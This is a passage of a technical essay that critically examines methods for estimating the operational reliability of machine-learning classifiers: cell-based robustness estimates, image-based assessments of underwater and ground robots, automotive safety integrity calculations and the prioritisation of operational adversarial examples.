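Dong and colleagues divide the square into cells. Each cell needs a single correct label, so it has to be smaller than the distance between the classes. They measure the distance between two points by the horizontal or vertical gap, whichever is larger. In their main dataset the closest red and green points are 0.004013 apart, so they choose cells with sides of 0.004 to ensure that no two data points of different colours share a cell. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

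The idea of a minimum distance comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured how far each image in four datasets is from the nearest image of another class. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, the smallest distances were three to seven times the change per pixel that robustness researchers usually test. Slightly altering every pixel of a cat photograph therefore doesn't turn it into a photograph of a dog.

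Dong and colleagues fit the profile by kernel density estimation, with a bandwidth of 0.2. The cells are small, so they multiply the density at each cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016, to get its probability, which is the weight wᵢ. They measure the uncertainty by refitting the density to many random resamples of the data and recording how much it varies.

To estimate a cell's failure rate, Dong and colleagues first decide its correct label. If the cell's data points all have the same colour, that colour is the label. If the cell is empty, they run the classifier on random points in it and treat the majority label as correct. If the cell contains both colours, they set its failure rate to 1 as a precaution, though this can't happen with the data that determined the cell size. In all other cells, they then draw points uniformly at random, and the share that the classifier mislabels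 is the estimate of the local failure rate λᵢ.

**Adding up.** If all the estimates are independent of one another, the mean and variance of λ are

E[λ] = Σ E[wᵢ] · E[λᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² · V[wᵢ] + E[wᵢ]² · V[λᵢ] + V[wᵢ] · V[λᵢ] )

In the variance, the first term comes from uncertainty about the profile and the second from uncertainty about the failure rates. The third is usually tiny. Treating λ as normally distributed then gives

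upper bound = E[λ] + z · √V[λ]

with z = 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

Suppose each weight in the three-cell example has a standard error of a tenth of its value, and a tester tries 1,000 random inputs per cell. The standard deviation of λ is then 0.0026 and the upper bound is 0.0277. Cell C accounts for 86% of the variance, so further work should start there. More data on how often inputs fall in C would help more than more tests, because uncertainty about C's weight contributes more than twice as much variance as uncertainty about its failure rate.

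### Probabilistic and worst-case robustness

Most research on robustness examines the worst case in a small region rather than the failure rate there. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes three versions of this problem: whether the region contains any input that changes the classifier's answer, how far one can move from the original input before the answer first changes, and which change to the input does the most damage. This approach suits security, because an attacker needs only one input that changes the answer, known as an adversarial example, and will search for it.

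In ordinary operation, disturbances such as rain and sensor noise aren't chosen to make the classifier fail, so Zhao considers it more useful to measure the share of the region that fails, and calls this probabilistic robustness. In the three-cell example, a worst-case check would fail all three cells, because each contains inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It would not distinguish A, where the classifier is wrong on one input in 1,000, from C, where it is wrong on one in five.

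The worst-case approach has its own measure of reliability. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines "astuteness" as the fraction of examples that a classifier gets right and for which no input within a given distance receives a different label. Dong and colleagues turn this into a probability within each cell:

λᵢ = 1 − ∫ I(the classifier gives x the correct label yᵢ) · OP(x | cell i) dx

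They call λᵢ the cell's "unastuteness". The correct label is essential to this measure. As they point out, a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is unreliable, yet it is perfectly robust because no change to the image alters its answer.

Zhao's guide compares the classifier's answers for nearby inputs with its own answer for the original input. The guide calls the average of this agreement over the profile total statistical robustness, and treats it as the same measure that the cell-based papers call reliability. The two are equal only if the classifier gets the original inputs right. For example, the always-"dog" classifier would score 100% on total statistical robustness. This difference matters for the results below.

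### Results for three datasets

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the challenge data and to two other synthetic datasets, one relatively sparse and one dense. In *ReAsDL*, the code published with the work, the classifiers are random forests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which divides the square with horizontal and vertical cuts. The trees vote on the colour of each point.

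| | Main dataset | Sparse dataset | Dense dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 62,500 | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| Training error | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Unweighted cell mean | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Estimate of λ | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Published "variance" | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| Upper bound (97.5%) | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |

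The "variance" row fits the upper bounds only if its values are standard deviations. For the main dataset, 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899, which matches the published bound. If 0.000004 were the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the bound would be 0.0088.

In the main dataset, the weighted estimate is 1.64 times the unweighted mean. Dong and colleagues explain that most errors occur near the class boundary, which runs close to the middle of the square, where points are most common. In the sparse dataset, the profile is nearly flat, so weighting changes the estimate little.

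All three estimates are well above one in 1,000, though they count both kinds of mistake and not only the dangerous one.

### A test error above the upper bound

The test error for the main dataset is 1.8%, or 3.7 times the upper bound. It is almost ten times the bound for the sparse dataset and 1.5 times the bound for the dense one.

Dong and colleagues consider these figures consistent. They infer from the low cell mean that the classifier is robust. They say their own estimate represents reliability under the profile, and describe it as a middle point between the cell mean and the test error. In their view, reliability is conceptually the product of robustness and the ability to generalise to new data.

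But if the test points come from the profile, the test error also estimates λ, the chance that the classifier gets the next point wrong. Evidence about robustness can make the estimate more precise, but 1.8% and 0.49% can't both be right. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. An error of 1.8% on 1,000 test points is 18 mistakes, and a classifier with a true rate of 0.49% would make that many only about four times in a million.

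So at least one of the method's assumptions must be wrong, or the test points don't follow the profile.

#### The data follow the profile

Dong and colleagues assume that the dataset represents the operational profile. They concede that this is often untrue in practice, because developers collect balanced training data so that the classifier learns every class. They propose reweighting the data, or adding simulated data and records from similar products with the help of domain experts, none of which requires labels. They also suggest updating the profile during operation.

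The assumption holds by design in the challenge because the assessor draws every point from the hidden distribution. A test set split off at random from those points follows the same distribution as the points used to fit the profile.

#### The density estimate is accurate

A bandwidth of 0.2 is fifty times the side of a cell, so smoothing blurs any fine structure in the profile. It also puts some of the probability outside the square, where there are no cells. If the points were spread evenly over the square, this share would be about 29%, and rescaling the weights to add up to one would raise the estimate for the main dataset from 0.0049 to 0.0069, which is still far below 0.018.

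The weights alone could explain the gap only if the average density in the places where the method finds errors were about six times the overall average, instead of the estimated 1.64 times. That is conceivable if the true profile has a sharp peak along the class boundary. In the sparse dataset, the density in those places would have to be ten times the average, although Dong and colleagues describe that dataset's profile as relatively flat.

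#### Inputs are spread evenly within a cell

Dong and colleagues expect inputs within a region this small to differ only by noise, which a uniform distribution can describe. They add that natural variations such as lighting may follow another distribution, and that a safety case has to justify the choice. In a square with a smooth profile, the density barely changes over a distance of 0.004, so treating it as uniform can't account for much of the gap.

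#### The estimates are independent

Dong and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is hard to justify, but defend it as mathematically convenient and common in similar reliability models. They suggest that a Bayesian model with joint priors might replace it.

The assumption mainly affects the width of the interval. Each data point's bump covers thousands of cells, so the cells in an area share errors in the density, and these errors don't cancel out. With 1,000 evenly spread points, the density at a given place has a standard error of about 3%. If the density were 3% too low wherever the classifier fails, the estimate for the main dataset would be too low by 0.00015, nearly forty times the published standard deviation of 0.000004. A realistic interval would be much wider, but it still wouldn't reach 0.018.

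### Labels chosen by the classifier's own vote

Dong and colleagues' remaining assumptions are that all points in a cell have the same correct label and that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. If both are true, the majority vote in an empty cell gives the correct label.

The vote affects most of the square, because 1,000 data points can occupy at most 1.6% of the 62,500 cells, and 10,000 points at most 16%. In the other cells, the method compares the classifier with itself.

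Suppose a cell has one correct label and the classifier gets a share q of its points wrong. The vote then produces a measured failure rate of

min(q, 1 − q)

If q is 2%, the measured rate is correct. If q is 90%, the majority label is wrong, so the measured rate is 10%. If the classifier gets the whole cell wrong, the measured rate is zero. When the cell has a single correct label, the vote can therefore lower the estimate but not raise it.

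In empty cells, the method goes back to measuring robustness without the correct label, which is the problem the "dog" example was meant to illustrate. A classifier that calls every point green when half the square is red has a true failure rate of 50% under a flat profile. With 1,000 data points, the cells containing red data points make up about 0.8% of the square. The method would find failures only in those cells, so it would put the failure rate at no more than about 0.8%.

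#### A boundary in the wrong place

The same thing happens with a good classifier that puts the boundary slightly in the wrong place. Suppose the profile is flat, the true boundary is a vertical line at 0.499, and the classifier has learned a line at 0.517. It misclassifies every point between the two lines, so the true failure rate is 1.8%.

Suppose also that the cells along this strip contain no data points. The strip covers four whole columns of cells and parts of two others. In five of the six columns the classifier gives the same answer everywhere, so the vote is unanimous and the measured failure rate is zero. In the last column, from 0.516 to 0.520, the answer changes a quarter of the way across, so the measured rate is 25%. The estimate of λ is 0.25 × 0.004, or 0.1%.

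A perfect classifier, with its line at 0.499, would get the same estimate of 0.1%, because its line also divides one column of cells into a quarter and three quarters. In empty cells, the estimate depends on the length of the classifier's boundary and the size of the cells, but not on whether the boundary is in the right place.

On average, a horizontal or vertical line through a cell leaves a quarter of it on the smaller side. For a boundary of length L and cells with side s, the unweighted cell mean is therefore about L · s / 4. The published mean of 0.002982 for the main dataset corresponds to a boundary length of about 3, the perimeter of a circle of radius 0.37 drawn in small horizontal and vertical steps. Halving the side of the cells would roughly halve the estimate, even with the same classifier.

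A small displacement of the boundary is enough to explain the test error. The boundary has length 3 and the density there is 1.64 times the average, so an average displacement of 0.0037, which is less than the width of one cell, gives a failure rate of 3 × 0.0037 × 1.64 = 0.018.

The three datasets fit this explanation. With sparse data, the classifier has less information about where the boundary lies, so it should misplace the boundary further. The gap between test error and estimate is largest for the sparse dataset and smallest for the dense one. Dong and colleagues also notice that the results agree better with more data, but they attribute this simply to the richer data.

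Another calculation separates the effect of the labels from that of robustness. It places a box the size of a cell around each test point and uses the point's true colour as the correct label. A random forest rarely changes its answer within such a small box, so the local failure rate would be close to 1 around most of the misclassified test points and close to 0 around most of the others. The average would be about 1.8%. Dong and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with new cases around the original points. Applying it to the test points in this way would remove most of the gap.

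#### The distance between classes

The assumption that each cell has a single label is also weaker than it looks. Dong and colleagues argue that any real classification problem whose inputs have a physical meaning has some minimum distance between classes. They accept that one can only estimate this distance from the available data, and recommend recalculating it as new labelled data arrive.

In the challenge, there may be no such distance. Siemens promises that the classes don't overlap, but this doesn't guarantee a gap between them. If points can fall anywhere near the edge of the red region, the smallest measured distance between a red and a green point will shrink toward zero as data accumulate. It is 0.0044 in the sparse dataset and 0.0020 in the dense one, though the shapes of the regions may also differ.

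The distance also doesn't help much in an empty cell. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that the separation property covers only the area around observed samples. An assessor who sees a red data point knows the colour of its cell, but cannot use it to determine with certainty the colour of a cell ten columns away.

#### Correcting the labels

Dong and colleagues call the vote a strong assumption wherever the classifier has "failure regions" in which it does worse than random guessing. They defend it by arguing that the classifier performs well overall, so errors in empty cells should be rare. But an overall accuracy of 98.2% is compatible with many small failure regions. The whole gap for the main dataset would arise if just 1.3% of the probability lay in empty cells that the classifier gets entirely wrong.

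They propose finding such regions with new methods or paying people to label more cells. A tester could start by counting how often the voted label is wrong for test points that fall in empty cells. If it is wrong with probability π, the expected failure rate of a cell with a unanimous vote is π instead of zero. Nearly all the probability lies in such cells, so λ rises by almost π. An assessor without enough test points could state a prior for π, an expert belief about how often the classifier fails. The published method in effect treats π as certain to be zero.

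After this correction, the overall estimate would depend heavily on the test error again. The cells would still be useful for showing where the failures are and for reweighting the results when the profile changes.

### Evidence beyond the square

Dong and colleagues also compared their method with simple random sampling on CORONET, a decision-tree model with 11 inputs. CORONET helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 and predicts how severe the disease will be. The method's results agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples, and it found rare failures more easily than random sampling when the disturbances to the inputs were very small. This is good evidence that the sampling within small regions works. But the comparison varied the size of the disturbance, so it provides little evidence about the labels of regions without data.

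Zhao's guide lists 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness, most of which study the region around a single input. It says the cell-based method explicitly connects such local results to an operational profile. It also says an assessor must take the distribution of inputs and disturbances from the profile, define a failure by what would harm the whole system, and set the size of each region by how far the correct label extends. Setting the region size was the weak point for the random forests.

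The guide treats the step from local estimates to a claim about a whole system as an open problem. Most of the methods it lists give a confidence measure for their own estimate, but there is no established way to carry these uncertainties through to the final claim. The cell-based formulas carry through the uncertainty from sampling and from the density estimate, but they have no term for wrong labels, which is why a bound with a stated confidence of 97.5% could be so far below the test error.

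Zhao also called for a benchmark to compare the estimators. *PRBench* (2025) has since provided a related benchmark, which compares 13 methods of training classifiers for probabilistic robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as robustness to most disturbances instead of all of them, which avoids some of the conservatism of worst-case training. A benchmark for estimators would ideally include problems like the Siemens square, where the organisers know the true labels everywhere and can calculate λ to any precision.

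The method's computing time grows quickly with the number of variables. At the published 0.04 seconds per cell, the 62,500 cells of the main dataset take about 42 minutes. A third variable at the same resolution would raise the number of cells to 15.6 million and the computing time to a week, and a fourth would take about five years. For camera images from their robots, Dong and colleagues therefore evaluate only a sample of small regions around recorded images.

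## Underwater and ground robots: estimating reliability from camera images

Dong and colleagues also assess a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot, both of which recognise objects with a camera. An image from the underwater vehicle has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. Even splitting the range of each number in half would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. No archive of images could fill a noticeable share of them, so they fit the profile to compressed images instead.

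### From pixels to a latent space

A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together, compresses the images. The encoder turns each image into a few numbers, called its code, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Training penalises differences between the original and rebuilt images. It also penalises codes that stray far from a standard normal distribution, which tends to keep the codes of similar images close together. The idea is that an image's label depends on features, such as an object's shape, that a few numbers can capture.

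For the underwater vehicle, each image's code is a point in an eight-dimensional latent space. Dong and colleagues fit a density to these points by kernel density estimation. To test the detector, they decode a point into a clean image and let every colour value vary by up to a fixed amount ε. Because ε is smaller than the estimated distance between classes, every image in the resulting region, which they call a norm ball, should have the same label as the recorded image. The method therefore no longer needs the classifier's vote to label empty cells.

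Eight dimensions are still a lot for kernel density estimation. By the rule given earlier, halving the error takes 64 times as much data with eight dimensions and 1,024 times as much with 16.

The density also depends on how the encoder arranges the images. Suppose clear and murky water are equally common, but the encoder spreads the murky images twice as widely along each of the eight axes. Their density is then 2⁸ = 256 times lower. Weighting each image by its density would give the murky half of the data only 0.4% of the total weight.

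### The weighted average

Testing one ball takes between 0.4 and 7 seconds in the image trials, so Dong and colleagues draw k of the n recorded images at random, with replacement. If wᵢ is the density at an image and λᵢ the local failure rate in its ball, the estimated probability of misclassification per input is

λ̂ = Σ wᵢ λᵢ / Σ wᵢ

with the variance

V = (Σ wᵢ λᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − λ̂²) / (k − 1)

The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is again λ̂ + 1.96 · √V.

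This variance covers only the error from random sampling. Dong and colleagues assume that errors in the densities and in the local failure rates are negligible by comparison. The formula also ignores that a few heavily weighted balls can dominate the result. If the latent points follow a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions, k balls weighted in this way contain about as much information as 0.32k equally weighted ones, so the true standard error is about 1.8 times what the formula gives. In 16 dimensions, the figures are about 0.10k and 3.2 times.

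More seriously, the estimator appears to count the profile twice. If the recorded images follow the profile, a random draw already picks common kinds of image more often, and multiplying by the density gives them extra weight again.

The three cells from the previous section had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and failure rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, which gave λ = 0.0227. If the cells are the same size, their densities are proportional to their probabilities. A plain average over randomly drawn images gives the correct 0.0227. Weighting those images by density makes the cells count in the proportions 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which lowers the estimate to 0.0054, about a quarter of the true value.

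Dong and colleagues treat the balls as a sampling frame, a list meant to represent all the separate regions of the input space. The weights would be right if each region appeared on the list once, but a list made from recorded images contains the common regions many times. The researchers acknowledge that building the frame can introduce bias, and recommend checking the frame and rebuilding it if necessary.

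If the collected images follow the operational profile, equal weights are enough. Otherwise, each weight should be the density in use divided by the density in the collected images, and the density in use has to come from separate records.

### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Within a ball, a network may fail on only one variation in a billion, which ordinary random sampling would hardly ever find. Dong and colleagues use a method that Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted from the statistics of rare events. For each image they take the highest score that the network gives to any wrong class and subtract its score for the correct class. The network fails when this margin reaches zero. Multilevel splitting approaches zero in stages:

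1. Draw N random images from the ball and calculate their margins.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N images again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or takes the margin below the level.
4. Repeat with a higher level each time until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived.

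If five rounds each keep 10% of the images and 30% of those in the sixth round are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

With typical settings of 10,000 images and 1,000 random steps per image, each round needs about ten million runs of the network. For a failure rate of one in a million, splitting needs about 60 million runs in total, while plain sampling needs 100 million for a standard error of 10%. The advantage is much greater for rarer failures. At a rate of one in 10¹², splitting needs about 120 million runs and plain sampling needs 10¹⁴.

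Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could be violated and the rest could not. Plain sampling with ten billion samples missed violations of eight properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, in about three seconds per property compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting would run forever on a property that can't be violated, so the algorithm stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

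For one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues obtain a local failure rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is the chance that random changes to individual pixels make the network fail. This rate is very weak evidence about the chance of failure in use, because even one wrongly labelled image in a million would matter far more.

### Handwritten digits and small photographs

The first trials use two standard collections, MNIST, which has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The autoencoders compress the MNIST images to 8 dimensions and the CIFAR-10 images to 16.

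The earlier paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, ranks the cells of the latent space by probability and tests only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. This leaves out rare conditions. The paper suggests testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the probability and counting the rest as failures, which would add one percentage point to the estimated probability of failure. Dong and colleagues instead sample balls at random.

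They also use adversarial training to produce a second network for each collection. This method replaces the training images with versions altered to increase the network's error, so that the network learns to resist small changes in the images.

| Collection and network | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training, earlier method | 2.35% | 3.7% |
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
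| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, earlier method | 8.53% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The normally trained MNIST networks in the two papers have the same test error, but the estimate falls by a factor of 77 from one method to the other. Dong and colleagues report that the equally weighted average for this network is above its test error, so the weights lower the estimate at least fiftyfold. They attribute the reduction to a very uneven profile, but counting the profile twice would exaggerate any unevenness.

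For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate is nearly four times the test error. Each colour value in a ball may change by up to a tenth of its range, so the images used for the estimate contain noise that the original photographs don't. The estimate is relevant to a camera that produces such noise, but the test error is the better guide for clean photographs like those in the collection.

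Adversarial training nearly doubles the test error on CIFAR-10 but cuts the estimated failure rate by more than two thirds. This may be partly because the method tests many balls around training images. The MNIST trial uses 70,000 balls, the same as the number of training and test images combined. If the CIFAR-10 balls also come from the whole dataset, five sixths of them surround training images. The adversarially trained network misclassifies only 0.13% of training images, compared with 16.28% of new images. Estimating reliability in the field therefore requires images that the network has never seen.

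### The underwater vehicle

The underwater vehicle is a simulated BlueROV2, a small commercial robot. Its mission is to follow a route, recognise and inspect objects such as pipelines, keep a safe distance from them and then dock. The simulated tank contains a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage. Dong and colleagues trained YOLOv3, an object detector, on images from a larger simulated pool. Random disturbances make each mission produce different images.

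Average precision measures how well the detector finds the objects of one class while avoiding false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect detector, but a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that 10% of objects are misclassified. Adversarial training lowered the mean over the six classes from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images. The docking cage had the largest drop, from 0.91 to 0.71, which matters because the vehicle has to dock at the end of every mission.

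Dong and colleagues publish the estimated failure rates only as curves that level off as k grows, without stating values. They interpret the curves much as they do those for CIFAR-10, saying that the profile is fairly flat, so weighting changes little, and that adversarial training lowers the estimated failure rate. As with CIFAR-10, adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

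It is doubtful that the balls contain realistic images. Dong and colleagues observe that the decoded images preserve the objects' essential features and blur the background, which they consider less important. But a detector can fail because of the background, for example when a pipe lies against a cluttered seabed. Blurring may remove that difficulty, and it could also cause failures that wouldn't occur on sharp images.

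The autoencoder's reconstruction loss on test images, 0.0030, gives an idea of the mismatch. If this is the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, as is usual, a typical colour value is off by 0.055. The ball allows each value to change by up to 0.06. If errors of this size were normally distributed, about 28% of the 196,608 values would differ by more than that, so the recorded image would lie far outside the ball meant to represent it.

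Decoding is unnecessary if the assessor has the original image. The assessor could place the ball around that image and use the autoencoder only to calculate weights. Dong and colleagues describe their tests this way in their conclusion, but in their account of the method they decode the latent points.

The dataset may also differ from the operational profile. The images come from routes that engineers programmed, past objects they placed in a tank. The fitted density describes those missions, but a real wind farm may have murkier water and cables covered in marine growth. Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence only if it is realistic, covers enough scenarios and is backed by some real tests. They plan trials in a physical wave tank. Operators could correct the mix of objects in the dataset by estimating how often a mission passes each kind.

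### The ground robot

The wheeled robot, a Jackal, drives in a real environment with five kinds of traffic sign. Dong and colleagues trained YOLOv3 normally and adversarially on the same images. The average precision on test images was:

| Sign | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Park | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Cycle | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cross | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One way | 0.99 | 0.52 |
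| Mean | 0.99 | 0.80 |

On training images the mean fell from 0.99 to 0.81. The estimates for this robot also appear only as curves, from which Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability, which it did not do in the earlier trials. The detector had become so much worse at recognising signs that its greater resistance to noise could not make up for it.

If reliability is the product of robustness and generalisability, as they suggest, then when generalisability falls from 0.98 to 0.81, robustness must rise by 21% to keep reliability the same. That is possible only if robustness was below 0.83 before. The product is helpful as an intuition, but it can't give an actual failure rate because average precision is not a probability of correct classification.

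The mean also gives each sign the same weight, and half of the drop comes from the one-way sign. If 80% of the signs on a route were cross signs and the other four kinds made up 5% each, the weighted average after adversarial training would be 0.94. If 80% were one-way signs instead, it would be 0.59. A profile over the five kinds of sign, which an operator could easily write down, would be more useful here than a density in a latent space.

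### From a misclassified object to an unsafe distance

Turning a failure rate into a safety requirement requires working out what the failures do to the vehicle. Dong and colleagues start with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry. A team of experts examines the connections between the parts of a system, using guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to find possible deviations.

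One connection carries data from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. A misclassification can introduce a wrong value here, which can lead to erratic navigation, a failed inspection, an unsafe distance or a collision. The proposed remedies include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping further away when the classifier is uncertain. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends the study by analysing the vehicle at three levels and then linking them, for example with Bayesian networks. This produced new guide words, as well as causes and remedies specific to machine learning.

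The next step is to arrange causes and consequences in a chain of events. In the published example, the chain leads from misclassifying an asset through three intermediate events to losing a safe distance. Several such chains with the same final event form a fault tree. An OR gate means any one of several faults is enough to cause the next event, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. The probabilities of independent faults multiply at an AND gate and, if small, approximately add at an OR gate.

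Once the tree contains probabilities, an engineer can work backwards from a target to a requirement for the detector. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle may come too close to an asset in at most one of 10,000 encounters. Thruster faults alone cause this in two of 100,000, and acoustic guidance fails to correct 1% of misclassifications. The permitted misclassification rate is (0.0001 − 0.00002) / 0.01 = 0.8%. If acoustic guidance tends to fail in the same conditions as the camera and fails to correct 10% of misclassifications, the permitted rate drops to 0.08%.

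Dong and colleagues assign no probabilities to misclassification or the other basic faults in the underwater vehicle's fault tree, and they set no limit for the final event. The required bound on λ therefore appears in the safety argument only as a symbol. To set the limit, they propose comparing the vehicle with the human divers and remote operators who now do such inspections. They warn that statistics on human performance may be lacking, and urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting them.

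λ is a rate per input, and the safety argument defines an input as the image in which an object first comes into view. This definition makes it more plausible that inputs are independent. At a rate of 0.8%, a mission that passes six objects has about a 5% chance of misclassifying at least one. A profile fitted to all recorded frames would weight objects by their time in view, so an object in view for a minute would count 60 times as much as one in view for a second.

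Classification is also only one of the four functions that Dong and colleagues identify in object detection. The detector must also locate the object, do so within a certain number of frames, and keep track of it. Dong and colleagues leave the arguments for these three functions to future work. A detector that correctly labels a pipe but places its end a metre too far away can still bring the vehicle too close. If each of the four functions failed independently in 1% of encounters, at least one would fail in 3.9% of them, and an assessment of classification alone would miss about three quarters of those encounters.

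### A calculation for a blocked motorway lane

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* traces the whole path from sensor failures to injuries, using numbers that BMW chose for illustration. It also bases its target on human performance. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the automated system's rate must be lower by some safety factor.

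The scenario is a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane in a traffic jam. Its risk is a product:

injury rate = rate of the scenario × probability that the system fails to react × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

According to fleet data, the scenario occurs once every 50 hours. If the system does not react, a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal. If this scenario may cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail to react in at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of cases. Showing this directly would take about two million trials without a failure.

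BMW's design needs fewer trials because it brakes when at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the obstacle. In the example, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Bayesian estimates with a uniform prior put their failure probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more sensors fail together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 22 times the permitted value. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a single unit would take about 90,000 trials without a failure.

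The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If some common cause made two sensors fail together once in 10,000 encounters, it would raise the combined failure probability about tenfold, and there would be a 90% chance of not seeing it in 1,000 encounters. For example, lidar and radar can both be poor at distinguishing stationary objects from the background. The framework therefore estimates sensor performance separately for each scenario and uses a Bayesian network to represent shared influences.

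BMW's engineers use fault trees only for early estimates, because fault trees treat each component as either working or failed. A late detection may still let the car brake and hit the obstacle at a lower speed. The engineers therefore describe each sensor by the distance at which it first measures the obstacle's position and speed accurately enough. This one variable covers localisation and timing, which the robot studies leave out.

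They then simulate 100,000 encounters, drawing speeds, positions and detection distances from distributions fitted to fleet data and test-track trials. The estimated probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, this gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, more than seven times the rate for human drivers in all situations combined.

The simulation shows that the car's own speed contributes most to the risk. At higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop. The engineers reject a lower top speed because drivers could then use the system much less often. Fleet data show that the obstructing vehicles usually come from a congested neighbouring lane, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They choose a limit that brings the estimated risk within the budget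 without having to improve the sensors.

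## Image classifiers: ranking failures by how likely they are in use

Like BMW's engineers, developers of image classifiers need to know which failures contribute most to the risk, because they can find far more than they can fix. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for misclassified variants of 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs. This standard attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. It found a misclassified variant of every photograph, although no colour value could change by more than 3% of its range. Random changes within the same limit would typically cause a failure about once in a million tries.

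A search for any failing input therefore succeeds almost everywhere, so it does little to help developers decide what to fix. If they can repair only 500 failures and choose them without considering how often each occurs in use, most of the repairs may be for images that no camera will ever record. These failures are like the IBM faults that each appeared once in 5,000 years of running.

### Operational adversarial examples

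Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, use the term "operational adversarial examples" for adversarial examples with a relatively high chance of occurring in future operation. Their short paper has no experiments, but proposes a loop:

1. Estimate the operational profile from data.
2. Choose seed images that are common under the profile and likely to have failures nearby.
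3. Search around each seed for failures that look natural.
4. Retrain the network on these failures.
5. Reassess its reliability under the profile, and start again if it misses the target.

The loop stops when the estimated failure rate is low enough, regardless of how many failures the search has found. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) proposes a related cycle that assesses and retrains a network on inputs from operation. These inputs are realistic by definition, but developers have to wait for the failures to happen.

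### Choosing the seeds

Huang and colleagues implemented the search. They call it hierarchical because it uses two distributions, one for the kinds of image that occur and another for natural-looking variations of a single image. They trained ten networks on each of five image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (faces).

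As in the robot studies, they compress the images with a variational autoencoder, here into codes of 4 to 32 dimensions, and then estimate the density of the codes with kernel density estimation. Each image's kernel has its own width, set by the encoder's uncertainty about that image's code.

They also need to know how close each image is to failure. Measuring every local failure rate would use up the testing budget that the ranking is meant to save, so they use quick indicators. One is how steeply the network's error rises as the pixels change. Another is the smallest difference between the network's output for the image and its outputs for images of other classes. Across the five collections, the correlation with measured local robustness was 0.60 to 0.75 for the first indicator and 0.56 to 0.79 for the second. They used the second in the later experiments. They put density and this measure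 of fragility on the same scale, multiply them, and take the images with the highest products as seeds.

The table compares 100 of these seeds with 100 random ones. The failure rates are geometric means for random pixel changes, assuming the published logarithms are natural.

| Collection | Density relative to random seeds | Local failure rate, random seeds | Local failure rate, chosen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
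| MNIST | 8.6 times | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.8 times | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 29% |
| SVHN | 4.1 times | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 times | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8% |
| CelebA | 3.5 times | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 20% |

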